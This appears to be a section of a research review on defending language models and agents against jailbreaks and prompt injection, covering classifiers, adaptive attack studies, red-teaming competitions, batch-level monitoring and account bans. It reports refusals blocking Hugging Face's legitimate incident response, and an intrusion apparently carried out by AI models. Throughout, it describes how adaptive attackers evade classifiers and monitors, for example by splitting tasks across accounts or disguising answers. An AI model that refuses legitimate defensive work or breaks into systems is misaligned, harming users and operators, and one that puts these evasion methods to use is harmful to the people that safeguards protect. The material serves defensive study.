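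Often only the attacker and the provider could see both the refused request and the one that followed. Anthropic requires 30-day retention of Fable customers' data, partly to study jailbreaks. A provider has no such record when an attacker switches to a model running on a private machine, which is possible with any model that is free to download.

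## Training, prompts and classifiers under adaptive attack

Anthropic's 99% figure for the new Fable 5 classifier covers one known technique, and most published defences have had similarly easy tests. According to Nasr and colleagues, developers usually test a new defence against a fixed collection of old attacks or a general-purpose search program not adapted to it. They adapted their own attacks to each of 12 published defences and beat most of them more than 90% of the time. Some recent models and classifiers have held up much better.

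### How the defences work

The easiest defence for a developer to add is text in the system prompt, the standing instructions an agent receives before any user message, that tells the model which parts of its input to follow. Spotlighting does this by putting special markers around trusted text. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after any untrusted material, so that the agent reads the real task last. RPO, which targets jailbreaks, uses an automated search to find wording that makes a model refuse known attacks. In each case, the defence and the attack both reach the model as text, so the defence works only if the model follows the defender's text over the attacker's.

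Developers can also train the model itself on attacks paired with the right responses. They hope it will learn a general habit, such as ignoring instructions that appear in data, and apply that habit to new attacks. StruQ and MetaSecAlign do this for prompt injection, and Circuit Breakers does it for jailbreaks.

A classifier checks a model's inputs or outputs without changing the model, so an attack has to get past both. If their errors were independent, an attack that beat each one 10% of the time would beat both 1% of the time. That estimate doesn't hold against an adaptive attacker, who searches for inputs that beat both at once.

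Data Sentinel and MELON each rely on a check that the attacker supposedly doesn't know about. Data Sentinel gives a separate model a small dummy task along with the untrusted text. If the model fails to do the task, something in the text probably redirected it. MELON runs the agent again but swaps the user's request for a harmless one. If the agent makes the same tool call both times, the call probably came from the untrusted text and not from the user.

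All of these defences judge one interaction at a time, without considering what the same person tried an hour earlier.

### Twelve defences against adaptive attackers

Nasr and colleagues chose the attacks they expected to work best on each defence. They tested eight of the 12 defences with an automated search and a competition between human attackers, both set in AgentDojo's simulated workplaces. They tested the other four with a language model that improved its attacks through reinforcement learning, and also tested RPO with a gradient-based search.

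The automated search kept a pool of payloads, and a language model rewrote the promising ones after seeing how the agent had responded. The search could query the agent up to 800 times in each of 80 test cases. Another model scored every attempt from 1 to 10, which gave the search more detailed feedback than success or failure alone. The reinforcement-learning attacker had five tries per session, with a score after each, and ran 32 sessions for every example. It could also read the part of each paper that explains how the defence works. The researchers checked the successful attacks by hand.

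Defensive instructions gave almost no protection. The search attack succeeded against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching at least 95% of the time, and the reinforcement learning attack succeeded against RPO 98% of the time. The successful attacks looked no different from those that worked on models without these defences.

Training on known attacks did no better. MetaSecAlign let through 2% of AgentDojo's fixed attacks but 96% of the adaptive ones, while StruQ and Circuit Breakers failed every time. Researchers had found years earlier that training an image classifier on a fixed set of altered pictures did not protect it from new ones. Generating fresh attacks during training helped, but only against the kind of attack used in training.

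CAISI had reported a similar problem in January 2025. The October 2024 Claude model resisted familiar attacks much better than the version before it. Staff from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks for this model on some of the tasks in AgentDojo's simulated office and tested them on the rest. The strongest familiar attack succeeded 11% of the time, and the strongest new one 81%. Testing only the familiar attacks would have missed most of the model's weakness.

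Filters were a little harder to beat. The search got past Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard and Google's Model Armor at least 90% of the time, and past PIGuard 71% of the time. Many of the successful payloads read like routine office messages, so a filter strict enough to stop them would also stop real ones.

Keeping the defence secret did not help much either. The attacker made the model protected by Data Sentinel do a different task with over 80% accuracy, about the same as with no defence. MELON failed 76% of the time against an attacker that knew nothing about it and 95% against one that knew exactly how it worked.

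The outcome also depended on the model behind the defence. The table gives attack success rates for two models in AgentDojo and the share of ordinary tasks that Gemini 2.5 Pro completed under each defence.

| Defence | Fixed attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Adaptive search, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Adaptive search, GPT-5 Mini | Tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 75% | 74% |
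| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 47% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 69% | 73% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 75% | 72% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 81% | 39% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 56% | 59% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 71% | 58% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 49% | 39% |

The fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even without a defence, so any defence tested against it on that model would have scored perfectly, even one that did nothing.

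Replacing Gemini 2.5 Pro with GPT-5 Mini reduced the search's success rate from 100% to 75%, almost as much as adding PIGuard to Gemini did. PIGuard also nearly halved the number of tasks Gemini completed. Smaller differences in the table may mean little, because each figure comes from one run of the search and results varied a lot between runs.

### The attackers' budget

Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with a lot of computing power because they wanted to know whether anyone could break a defence, not how much computing that would take. In their view, a defence that can be broken with a day's work on ordinary hardware should not count as secure.

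The search rarely needed all 800 queries. The median successful attack on Gemini 2.5 Pro took 13 queries without a defence and between 14 and 46 with one. The defences therefore slowed the attacker down, but successful attacks still needed few queries. However, the search program had access to the agent's responses and the filters' confidence scores, so somebody sending payloads by email might need many more attempts.

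More than 500 people entered the competition, which had $20,000 in prizes. They could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls as it worked, which is more than most real attackers see. Together, they beat every challenge. People succeeded in all 29 scenarios that both they and the search program attempted, while the program succeeded in 69% of them.

That comparison treats several hundred people as one attacker, so it counts a scenario as broken if any of them succeeded. Of the three people who tried all 29 scenarios, the best broke 75% and the other two did worse than the program.

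Single submissions succeeded much less often. Against MELON, the rate was between 0.0% and 2.4%, depending on the model. Some of these rates are hard to interpret because the competition rewarded the shortest successful payload. People who had found one kept submitting trimmed versions, and each new success raised the rate. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, 23.8% of submissions succeeded with PromptGuard on and only 9.3% with it off, but the filter is unlikely to have helped the attackers.

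### Models that resisted

Some newer models have done much better against attackers who adapt. Leong (2026), in *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary*, tested agents that could delete files. A false record in the agent's memory contained an instruction to delete files, which contradicted another record's instruction to keep them. A program rewrote the false record over several generations, without access to the defence's wording.

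Within 50 queries, the program found a payload that worked every time against GPT-4.1-mini, even with the defensive instruction that had worked best for that model. A second version of the program, built on a different language model, found a payload that worked on all 120 tasks in a new set. Claude Sonnet 5 made no forbidden tool call in 900 queries over 20 generations.

The two models faced different attackers. The program that attacked Sonnet 5 used GPT-4.1-mini to write its payloads, and a stronger model might have found an attack that worked. Leong published the study in August 2026 and withdrew several of its claims in October, though not these. The payload that had worked on GPT-4.1-mini later stopped working, and Leong could not determine why.

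The public competition behind Gray Swan's newer benchmark tested more models with many more attackers. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 models. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent carried out the harmful action and its final reply gave the user no sign of it.

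About 3.2% of the attempts succeeded. The rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and at least one attack succeeded against every model. Attackers beat Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results, and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. Successes continued at a roughly steady rate, so the attackers showed no sign of running out of ideas.

A model's general ability was a poor guide to how well it resisted attacks. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had similar scores on a hard science test, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. Training a model to resist attacks did not guarantee a good result either. Meta's SecAlign, which had such training and which Nasr and colleagues had beaten, did worse than the Claude and GPT models. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, by CAISI staff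 who helped with the analysis, suggests that organisations could use such comparisons when choosing a model.

Attacks that had beaten a strong model usually worked on weaker ones, but the reverse was rare. Dziemian and colleagues selected 44 attacks from the competition that had beaten Opus 4.5, and these worked 44–81% of the time on the other models. None of the attacks they selected that had beaten Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. A test built from attacks on weak models will therefore make a strong model look safer than it is.

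The competition's rates do not estimate how often agents get hijacked in ordinary use. The attackers had an easier job in that they could read the conversation up to the point of the attack and knew exactly which tool call the agent had to make, although having to hide the attack from the user made it harder. Opus 4.5 and the other robust models carried out the harmful action in 1–3% of attempts, but they often revealed it in their replies. Most of the models also ran without extended reasoning, which may have made them more vulnerable.

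### Why zero successes does not prove immunity

Suppose an attack has a probability $p$ of success at each attempt and fails $N$ times in a row. The largest $p$ that would still produce such a run at least 5% of the time satisfies

$$(1-p)^N = 0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p = 1-0.05^{1/N} \approx \frac{3}{N}$$

For 900 attempts, this is about 0.33%, or one success in 300. Sonnet 5's result is compatible with any success rate from zero to roughly that.

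Even this limit is too optimistic, because it assumes 900 independent attempts. Leong's program produced 20 generations of related payloads, so a bad idea in the early ones would probably have carried over into many of the later ones. The limit also applies only to that attacker and that task. No attack on Opus 4.5 succeeded in 24 of the competition's 37 scenarios, so a test confined to those 24 would have found no successful attacks at all. A better attacker can also produce very different results, as Opus 5's coding results showed when Gray Swan used the stronger version of Shade.

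Rewording an attack can be enough to make it succeed. In one of Leong's experiments, GPT-5.5 ignored a false record full of conspicuous claims of authority in all 119 trials, but in the same session it obeyed calmer versions 81–100% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted three of four reworded attacks but carried out the deletion in 69.3% of trials with the fourth.

A model may also score zero for reasons unrelated to security. In one of Leong's set-ups, Gemini 3 Flash Preview never made a forbidden deletion, but it also failed to carry out any of the 50 deletions the user had authorised. It was not using the tool at all, so the result is not evidence that it resists attacks.

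Measured success rates also depend on what counts as a success. In an experiment with 29 models and about 14,300 trials, Leong originally counted an attack as successful only if the agent's tool call named the protected folder, which gave an average success rate of 1.21%. But many agents had tried to delete the folder containing it, which would normally destroy the protected files too. Counting those calls raised the average to 12.9%, and counting every deletion raised it to 20.2%. OpenAI's o3 had a rate of zero under the original rule and 2.7% under the broader one. Leong chose the broader rule only after seeing the data, but it is closer to what a user would care about.

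### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic has the strongest published record for a classifier, focused on the narrow subject of help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe the first version in *Constitutional Classifiers*. They wrote a constitution, a set of rules listing permitted and forbidden kinds of content. For chemistry, the permitted list includes school lessons and common medicines. A language model without the usual safety training then wrote both permitted and forbidden requests and answers.

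Software translated and paraphrased these examples and added known jailbreak techniques to make the collection larger and more varied. Sharma and colleagues trained one classifier on the requests and another on the answers. The second classifier scores an answer as the model writes it and stops the answer once the score passes a threshold. To cover a new danger, the developer can change the rules and generate new examples.

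They were mainly trying to stop universal jailbreaks, which are single strategies that work on nearly all the forbidden questions in a subject. They reasoned that someone without expertise would need many detailed, correct answers to carry out a complicated process, so one leaked answer is much less dangerous than a method that unlocks them all.

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. Participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more on ten forbidden questions. Nobody got answers to all ten with even half the detail that an unprotected model would give, although some harmful information got out. Anthropic traced one apparent success to a fault in the surrounding software, which had let through up to 128 more tokens after the classifier triggered.

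According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the prototype was too strict for everyday use because it refused many harmless requests, and it also needed a lot of extra computing power. An improved version raised the refusal rate on real traffic by only 0.38 percentage points and used 23.7% more computing power. In automated tests, it cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. However, human attackers had spent their thousands of hours on the strict prototype, not this version. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that someone found a universal jailbreak in a bounty programme.

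*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) addresses two weaknesses found in further testing. Attackers could scatter a request through harmless material, or get the model to disguise its answer so that it looked innocent on its own. Such disguises also made the model less useful to the attacker. Two of them reduced Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions from 74% to 49% and 32%.

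The first change was to replace the separate checks with an "exchange classifier", which reads each answer together with the request. This made disguised answers easier to recognise but raised the computing cost by half. Cunningham and colleagues then put a cheaper classifier in front, so that the expensive one had to read only suspicious exchanges. In the final design a probe does the first check, using activations that the model has already computed. It passes about 5.5% of traffic to a second classifier, and the system combines their scores:

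$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

The combination works better than either part alone because the two tend to make different mistakes.

The next table compares the versions. Here, a serious jailbreak means a single strategy that got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| Version | Serious jailbreaks found | Attempts | Added computing cost (first design = 100) | Share of real traffic refused |
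|---|---|---|---|---|
| First design, rebuilt | 13 | 695,000 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The final version clearly uses much less compute than the first design, but its gain in security is less certain because there were so few serious jailbreaks. At the first design's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 serious jailbreaks on average, but one or none about 12% of the time. The final version could therefore have this record by luck even if it were no more secure than the first.

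Anthropic reports an 87% reduction in the refusal rate, measured against the 0.38% in the 2025 paper. The final rate is about a third lower than that of the rebuilt first design.

Nobody in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for the system with two classifiers in sequence, but experts outside the programme did, with considerable effort and automated tools. Attackers spent about 1,700 hours on the final version without finding one, but the earlier system shows that such a record does little to guarantee that none exists.

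These results look very different from those for the four filters that Nasr and colleagues tested, but the two groups defined a successful attack differently. Nasr and colleagues needed one successful payload per scenario, while Anthropic's attackers had to find one strategy that worked on most of the questions. If a single leaked answer counts as failure, the 2025 prototype failed too. Anthropic's classifiers are also larger language models, and its attackers had no search program that used the classifier's confidence scores.

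The subject matter probably helped as well, because detailed instructions for making a weapon are recognisable in almost any context. An agent's tool call to send a file may be harmful only because the address is wrong, and a classifier that looks for dangerous content would miss it. The record of Constitutional Classifiers on weapons questions is therefore weak evidence of how well a similar classifier would protect an agent's actions.

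### Legitimate work that gets blocked

Lowering any classifier's alarm threshold can stop more attacks, but it also blocks more honest users. Because attacks are rare, even a small error rate can mean that most blocks are mistakes. Suppose 100 of every million requests are attacks, and a classifier catches 95 of them. If it also blocks 0.38% of the harmless requests, it makes about 3,800 mistakes, and only one block in 41 is correct. If it blocks 0.05%, it makes about 500 mistakes, and roughly one block in six is correct.

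An average also doesn't show who gets blocked. Most people never ask about anything that resembles a weapon or a cyberattack, while a chemist or a security specialist may do so routinely. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

This problem affected Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets, in July 2026, while the company was responding to a break-in by an autonomous AI system. Its security team wanted to use language models to analyse a log of more than 17,000 of the intruder's actions. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the team first tried leading commercial models. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands and the safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker".

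The team switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download, and ran it on the company's own hardware. This also kept the stolen credentials in the log from leaving the company. The analysis would normally take days, but the team finished it in hours with the model's help.

Accounts of the incident differ in some details. Fortune's *Hugging Face turns to Chinese open source AI* (2026) refers to one unnamed American model, while Hugging Face writes of several models and providers. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies the models as Claude Opus and Fable. Cisco Talos says the refusal delayed the response, but Hugging Face mentions no delay in its account.

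Cisco Talos calls this hindrance to defenders a "safety penalty" and argues that it favours attackers, who can use models without safeguards. The intruder in this case turned out to be a group of OpenAI's models, so the incident is better evidence of how safeguards hinder defenders than of how criminals avoid safeguards. Hugging Face said the case was not an argument against safety measures on commercial models. It advised other companies to choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need one.

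Cisco Talos also suggests a system that automatically sends refused requests to an unrestricted model on the company's own machines. That would suit an investigator whose requests are all legitimate. But if an agent also reads untrusted text, the system could pass an attacker's refused request to a model that won't refuse it.

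## Watching the whole series of attempts

An attacker who needs thousands of attempts to get past a classifier leaves them all in the provider's records. Each may look harmless, or like a stray request that the classifier has already dealt with. Batch-level monitoring means looking for suspicious patterns across many interactions instead of judging each one alone.

### What a long search leaves behind

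The main evidence for this approach comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI companies' safeguards by attacking them. Its paper *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reported in February 2026 that an automated attack had succeeded against both Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers and OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5. The attack used only whether the classifier blocked each input as feedback.

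The attack took about 660,000 queries against Anthropic's system, which cost roughly $330, and 800,000 against OpenAI's, which cost roughly $210. Those prices would deter hardly anyone, but the number of queries is a bigger obstacle. Somebody sending 100 messages a day would need 18 years to reach 660,000. If a provider limited each account to one message a minute, a single account would need 15 months.

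Many of the queries also set off the classifier. According to *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*, the conference paper on the same work, such attacks are hard to stop in individual interactions but cause "a relatively large number of flags" while the attacker is developing them.

AISI used accounts that were exempt from bans, and it says that repeated flags on a standard account would probably have led to a ban. The study therefore shows that the classifiers alone could not stop the search, but it doesn't show whether an outsider could have finished it. Bans might not have been enough either, because an attacker can open more accounts. Suppose that half of the 660,000 queries triggered a block and that the provider closed each account after 100 blocks (the share and the limit are invented). The attacker would use up 3,300 accounts. How hard that would be depends on what a new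 account costs and whether the provider checks identities.

AISI recommended batch-level monitoring because it thought better classifiers alone would struggle against a general search method, which has no single trick to patch. It shared the results with both companies before publication, and both developed mitigations against this attack. AISI does not describe the mitigations or say how well they work. It withheld some details of the method, and a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce it even with AISI's help.

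Expert testers still find jailbreaks. According to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), by the US think tank CNAS, AISI found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours in April 2026. AISI later developed one for single exchanges with Claude Fable 5 within hours and extended it to agents' longer tasks within days. These times measure how long the testers worked, so they don't show how many queries a monitor would have seen.

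### Linking, scoring and responding

To see a series of attempts, a provider first has to connect them, most simply by account. In 2019, researchers proposed a detector for image classifiers that flagged users whose new pictures were too similar to their earlier ones. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) points out that an attacker with several accounts can avoid the account check in such methods, and that some harmless series, such as stills from a security camera, also look repetitive.

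A provider can also link requests by what they say, whichever account they come from. Software turns each request into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. It then compares the new embedding $e$ with the average embedding $c$ of each existing group, often using

$$\cos(e,c)=\frac{e\cdot c}{\lVert e\rVert\,\lVert c\rVert}$$

which is close to 1 when the two point in nearly the same direction. The request joins the closest group if the similarity is high enough, and otherwise starts a new one. Comparing a request with a few thousand averages is much cheaper than comparing it with every earlier request, so a provider can do it while users wait.

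Some patterns appear only in the traffic as a whole. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (2026) studies people who copy a model by collecting its answers. Each of their accounts sends no more queries than an ordinary user, so any sign of the campaign lies in how the accounts relate to one another. A statistical test can show whether a batch of traffic differs by more than chance from a sample known to contain no attacks. *Adaptive and interpretable two-sample test as a batch-level tool for AI safety* applies such a test to a model's internal activations and reports better detection than standard tests of this kind. The main difficulty is that a few attack queries barely change the average of a large batch.

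After linking a series of attempts, the provider has to decide how suspicious it is. Even a count of blocks can help. If a classifier wrongly blocks 0.05% of ordinary requests, a user who sends 1,000 of them would get half a block on average. If the blocks were independent, fewer than one such user in a billion would get ten or more. But a chemist whose work sets off the classifier 1% of the time would average ten blocks over the same number of requests.

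Providers therefore look at more than the count. Microsoft says its abuse monitoring considers how often harmful content appears, how severe it is, and whether the behaviour seems intentional, as with recurring jailbreak attempts. The company reviews flagged material again before deciding what to do. An organisation that runs its own AI service can start with a simpler check, such as Elastic's *Unusual High Confidence Content Filter Blocks Detected*, a published rule for logs from Amazon's Bedrock service. Every ten minutes, it searches the past hour for repeated high-confidence blocks. The short window is better suited to catching fast automated attacks than a person who tries again each evening.

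Whether a monitor should flag refused requests depends on its purpose. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) found that monitors flagged conversations even when the model had refused. Those flags are false alarms if the aim is to find harm that an agent has done, but a monitor meant to catch someone searching for a jailbreak has to flag refused requests.

The provider can then choose a response that fits the strength of the evidence. Google lists four steps for customers who break the rules of its Gemini API: an email to discuss the problem, temporary usage limits, temporary suspension, and permanent closure for serious violations. Usage limits make sense when the evidence is weak, because they barely delay an honest user with ten more questions but can add months to a search for a jailbreak that needs hundreds of thousands of queries.

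Timing matters more for agents than for chatbots. Anthropic uses offline monitoring alongside Fable 5's classifiers. Offline monitoring examines interactions after they happen, so it can lead to a ban but cannot recall an email that an agent has already sent.

### Tests of similarity monitoring

In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) tested a real-time monitor designed to catch attackers who divide a cyberattack among many accounts so that each session looks innocent. An ordinary monitor scores every request, and software groups similar requests from all users. When a group contains enough suspicious material, a language model reads it together and decides whether to refuse the latest request. Only a few requests reach that step, so about 99% of traffic has almost no extra delay.

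Brown and colleagues tested their monitor on simulated attacks hidden among harmless conversations. With 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one, it caught 65.8% of the attacks and refused something in 1.47% of the harmless conversations. A monitor that judged each conversation separately caught 55% at the same false-alarm rate. With a ratio of ten to one, their monitor caught 81–87%, compared with 75% for the monitor that judged conversations separately, at a similar false-alarm rate. Real services probably have far more than 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one, so even the 100-to-1 result may overstate how many attacks the monitor would catch in practice.

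Six people then attacked successive versions of the monitor for two months. They could see its scores and groupings, and they made more than 100,000 attacks under 1,159 user IDs. The monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks, which it was not designed for, because the attackers reused variants of the same attack after changing IDs. It flagged harmful requests more often when other sessions contained more related activity. A longer history within one conversation helped only up to a point. Brown and colleagues used what they learned to improve the monitor, so the exercise was not an independent test of the final version. They say an attacker who works hard to disguise the tasks can still complete part of an attack.

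*Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking* (Sabolić, Basani and colleagues, November 2026) tested the AISI recommendation more directly. Some of the researchers had also worked on the AISI attack. The team adapted the monitor by Brown and colleagues and tested it with 35 harmful requests. Adding it to a classifier cut the success rate of the AISI attack from 77% to 0%, and that of PAIR from 80% to 9%. Once the monitor flagged a group of similar requests, it blocked every later request that joined the group, so the attacker no longer learned anything from the replies.

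However, attackers who redesigned their methods with the monitor in mind succeeded up to 100% of the time. The monitor also raised the share of harmless traffic blocked, from 0.35% to 3.5%, and an attacker who controlled only 0.1% of the traffic could roughly double that share.

The defender in these experiments could block groups of requests, but it had no account data, so it could not suspend anyone or tell whether 50 similar requests came from one person or 50. Its classifiers were general-purpose models following instructions, not trained for the task. The results are a good reason not to rely on similarity alone, but they don't show how well the same attackers would do if every block also counted against an account.

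### A defence that learns during the attack

Refusals can also give the defender feedback. *Online Learning Defense against Iterative Jailbreak Attacks via Prompt Optimization* (Kaneko, Talat and Baldwin, 2025) describes a defence that changes as attempts arrive. A small language model rewrites every request before the main model sees it. The small model first learns to turn jailbreaks back into the plain harmful requests behind them. Reinforcement learning then rewards it when the main model refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones well.

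Training continues once the system is in use. If the main model's reply contains one of 208 stock refusal phrases, the system treats the request as harmful and adjusts the rewriter so that the main model is more likely to refuse similar requests. The updates apply to all users, so an attacker cannot undo them by opening a new conversation or account.

A long run of near-identical attacks could push the rewriter too far in one direction. To prevent this, Kaneko and colleagues split each proposed update into a part $g_{\parallel}$ that points the same way as recent updates and a part $g_{\perp}$ that is new. The system then applies

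$$g' = \lambda g_{\parallel} + g_{\perp}$$

with $\lambda = 0.01$, which keeps only 1% of the repeated part. It also retrains on stored examples of harmless and harmful requests so that the rewriter does not forget them. Removing the damping raised attack success on Llama 3 by about 11 percentage points.

The tests used five automated attacks, including PAIR and TAP, although one could not run against GPT-4o mini. The table gives the range of success rates across the attacks, as judged by a classifier called Llama Guard.

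| Main model | No defence | Rewriter without updates | Rewriter with updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 62–73% | 40–47% | 23–33% |
| OLMo 2 (13B) | 78–90% | 48–58% | 32–38% |
| Llama 3 (70B) | 91–99% | 45–62% | 30–36% |

The updates helped, but about a quarter to a third of the attacks still succeeded. All three models are old, and current ones start from much lower attack success rates.

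The defence did not seem to worsen answers to harmless requests. Kaneko and colleagues measured perplexity, which is lower when a model finds a good reference answer more probable. With the full defence, perplexity fell from 6.8 to 5.9 for GPT-4o mini and from 7.2 to 6.3 for OLMo 2. It fell less for Llama 3, and that change was not statistically significant. Perplexity was slightly lower still with the rewriter without updates. The updates added an average delay of a few milliseconds.

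However, perplexity does not measure how many harmless requests the system refused, and the test used everyday questions that rarely look dangerous. Because the system treats any refusal as a sign of harm, a mistaken refusal could lead it to refuse more harmless requests. The stored harmless examples should limit this, but a test with harmless requests that look unsafe would show how much they help.

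The attacks ran against the defended model and could react to its replies, so this was a harder test than a fixed list of prompts. The rewriter also had not trained on the attack it faced. But nobody used knowledge of the defence to redesign an attack. When Nasr and colleagues did this, they beat most of the defences they studied, so a determined attacker may succeed more often than these attacks did. Kaneko and colleagues acknowledge that protection against new kinds of attack remains uncertain.

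### How false alarms limit monitoring

A monitor that flags accounts has the same problem as a classifier that blocks requests: when attackers are rare, most of its alarms can be mistakes. Suppose a service has a million active accounts in a given week, and 50 of them belong to people searching for jailbreaks. The monitor flags 90% of those 50 and 0.1% of the honest accounts. All these numbers are invented. The monitor flags 45 attackers and about 1,000 honest users, so the probability that a flagged account belongs to an attacker is

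$$\frac{0.9\times 50}{0.9\times 50+0.001\times 999{,}950}\approx 4.3\%$$

If the provider suspended every flagged account, 22 honest users would lose access for each attacker.

A second review would make suspensions much more accurate. If reviewers cleared 98% of the flagged honest accounts and confirmed 90% of the flagged attackers, about 20 honest users and 40 attackers would be suspended, so two in three suspensions would be correct. At 15 minutes per account, the reviews would take about 260 hours a week, or the full-time work of six or seven people. Without a review, at least half of the flags would be correct only if the monitor wrongly flagged no more than about one in 22,000 honest accounts.

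The invented share of attackers, one in 20,000, is not unusually low. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) estimates from an analysis of 250,000 conversations that about 0.002% of conversations, or one in 50,000, included requests that broke the company's election rules. This figure counts conversations, not accounts, and the rules are unrelated to jailbreaks, but it gives an idea of how rare one kind of violation can be.

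Repeated checks make a monitor more likely to catch an attacker, but also more likely to flag an honest user. A monitor that detects only one attack attempt in ten will still detect at least one of 50 independent attempts more than 99% of the time. But if each check of an honest user has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, 100 independent checks have a 9.5% chance of producing at least one. This is a serious problem for agents because they can work for hours. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026), some harmless sessions ran to about a million tokens, which created many chances for a false alarm.

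When researchers replayed successful attacks by Shade, that monitor caught most of them. Of the 88 harmful behaviours tested, it reduced the number with at least one undetected success from 77 to 16.

Some monitors do much worse. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) tested one that adds up signs of harm over a conversation. Of the 6,000 conversations in the test, 42% ended in a successful jailbreak. The monitor raised an alarm in 12.1% of the jailbroken conversations and 15.1% of the others, so flagging the same number of conversations at random would have caught more jailbreaks. In role-play attacks, each message is polite and harmless on its own, so the total stays low even when the monitor tracks the whole conversation.

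### Bans and appeals in practice

Companies publish some enforcement figures, but these don't show how well they detect jailbreak searches. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, almost eight times the 1.45 million it reported for the previous six months (Anthropic, 2026). The totals cover every kind of violation, including use from unsupported countries.

Appeals give a rough idea of how many bans were mistaken. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元's *离谱，Claude半年封杀1140万账号！申诉后仅4.2万翻案* (2026) cites Anthropic's July report, in which 42,000 of 398,000 appeals succeeded. In the previous six months, about 1,700 of 52,000 had succeeded. The success rate rose from 3% to 11%, which could mean that more bans were wrong, that reviewers became more generous, or that different people appealed. The 42,000 successful appeals are 0.4% of the bans, but that is not the rate of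 wrongful bans, because most people who lost an account never appealed.

Enforcement also costs the provider money. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026), customers who broke Anthropic's rules brought in an estimated 5–7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. The company told investors that tighter restrictions could slow its growth. Providers therefore have a commercial reason to tolerate doubtful accounts, although a serious incident could cost them more.

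### Privacy

To link attempts, a provider must keep records on every user, the great majority of whom have done nothing wrong. Counting blocks requires only an account identifier, a time and a result. Similarity monitoring requires the text itself or something derived from it, and the monitor by Brown and colleagues gives a language model material from several users' sessions at once. An honest user's conversation can therefore be reviewed because strangers sent something similar.

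Keeping records for longer makes it possible to link attempts made weeks apart, but exposes more private material if the records leak. Anthropic's 30-day retention for Fable is one compromise. Google allows only authorised employees to review data, and uses logs kept for abuse monitoring solely to enforce its policies, not to train models. These limits protect customers, but the limit on training would also prevent Google from using those logs for a defence like the one by Kaneko and colleagues, which has to train on refused requests.

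Summaries can reduce how much a reviewer sees, although software still has to process the full text to write them. Sabolić and colleagues also tested a design based on Clio, a system for studying usage patterns, in which the model that judges a group reads short summaries instead of the original messages. This design stopped the unmodified AISI attack completely, but a redesigned attack succeeded 94% of the time.

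### Attackers without an account

Suspending accounts doesn't stop a third party who hides instructions in a web page. If an agent follows them, the harmful tool call comes from the victim's account, so a ban would punish the victim. The Nx malware created the same problem by sending its requests from infected computers as if their owners had typed them.

A provider could still look for a common source. If the same passage turns up in many users' tool results shortly before their agents do something unusual, the provider can warn those users and block the page or sender for everyone. This works best against mass mailings and popular pages, because a payload written for one person's inbox may appear only once.

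Blocking by address already exists for other purposes. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) says the company and its search provider act against web addresses with illegal or prohibited content, such as child sexual abuse material. The same method could block pages with known payloads, but an attacker can easily move the text to a new address.

Monitors can also watch what agents do. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, monitors that focused on an agent's actions could separate hijacked runs from harmless ones, while monitors that focused on content could not do so reliably. But when an attacker had divided a harmful task into steps, the action-based monitors raised their first alarm during the harmful part in only 33–50% of the harmful runs.

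Third parties may be easier to notice while they are still developing a payload. If they practise on an agent from the same provider, they need an account, and the provider has a record of their attempts, as it does for any other attacker. Practising on a downloaded model leaves the provider no record, but in the competition Dziemian and colleagues studied, attacks that had beaten weaker models rarely worked on the strongest ones. An attacker who wants to hijack a leading model may therefore have to practise on that model, where its provider can watch.

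## Limiting what an agent can do when refusal fails

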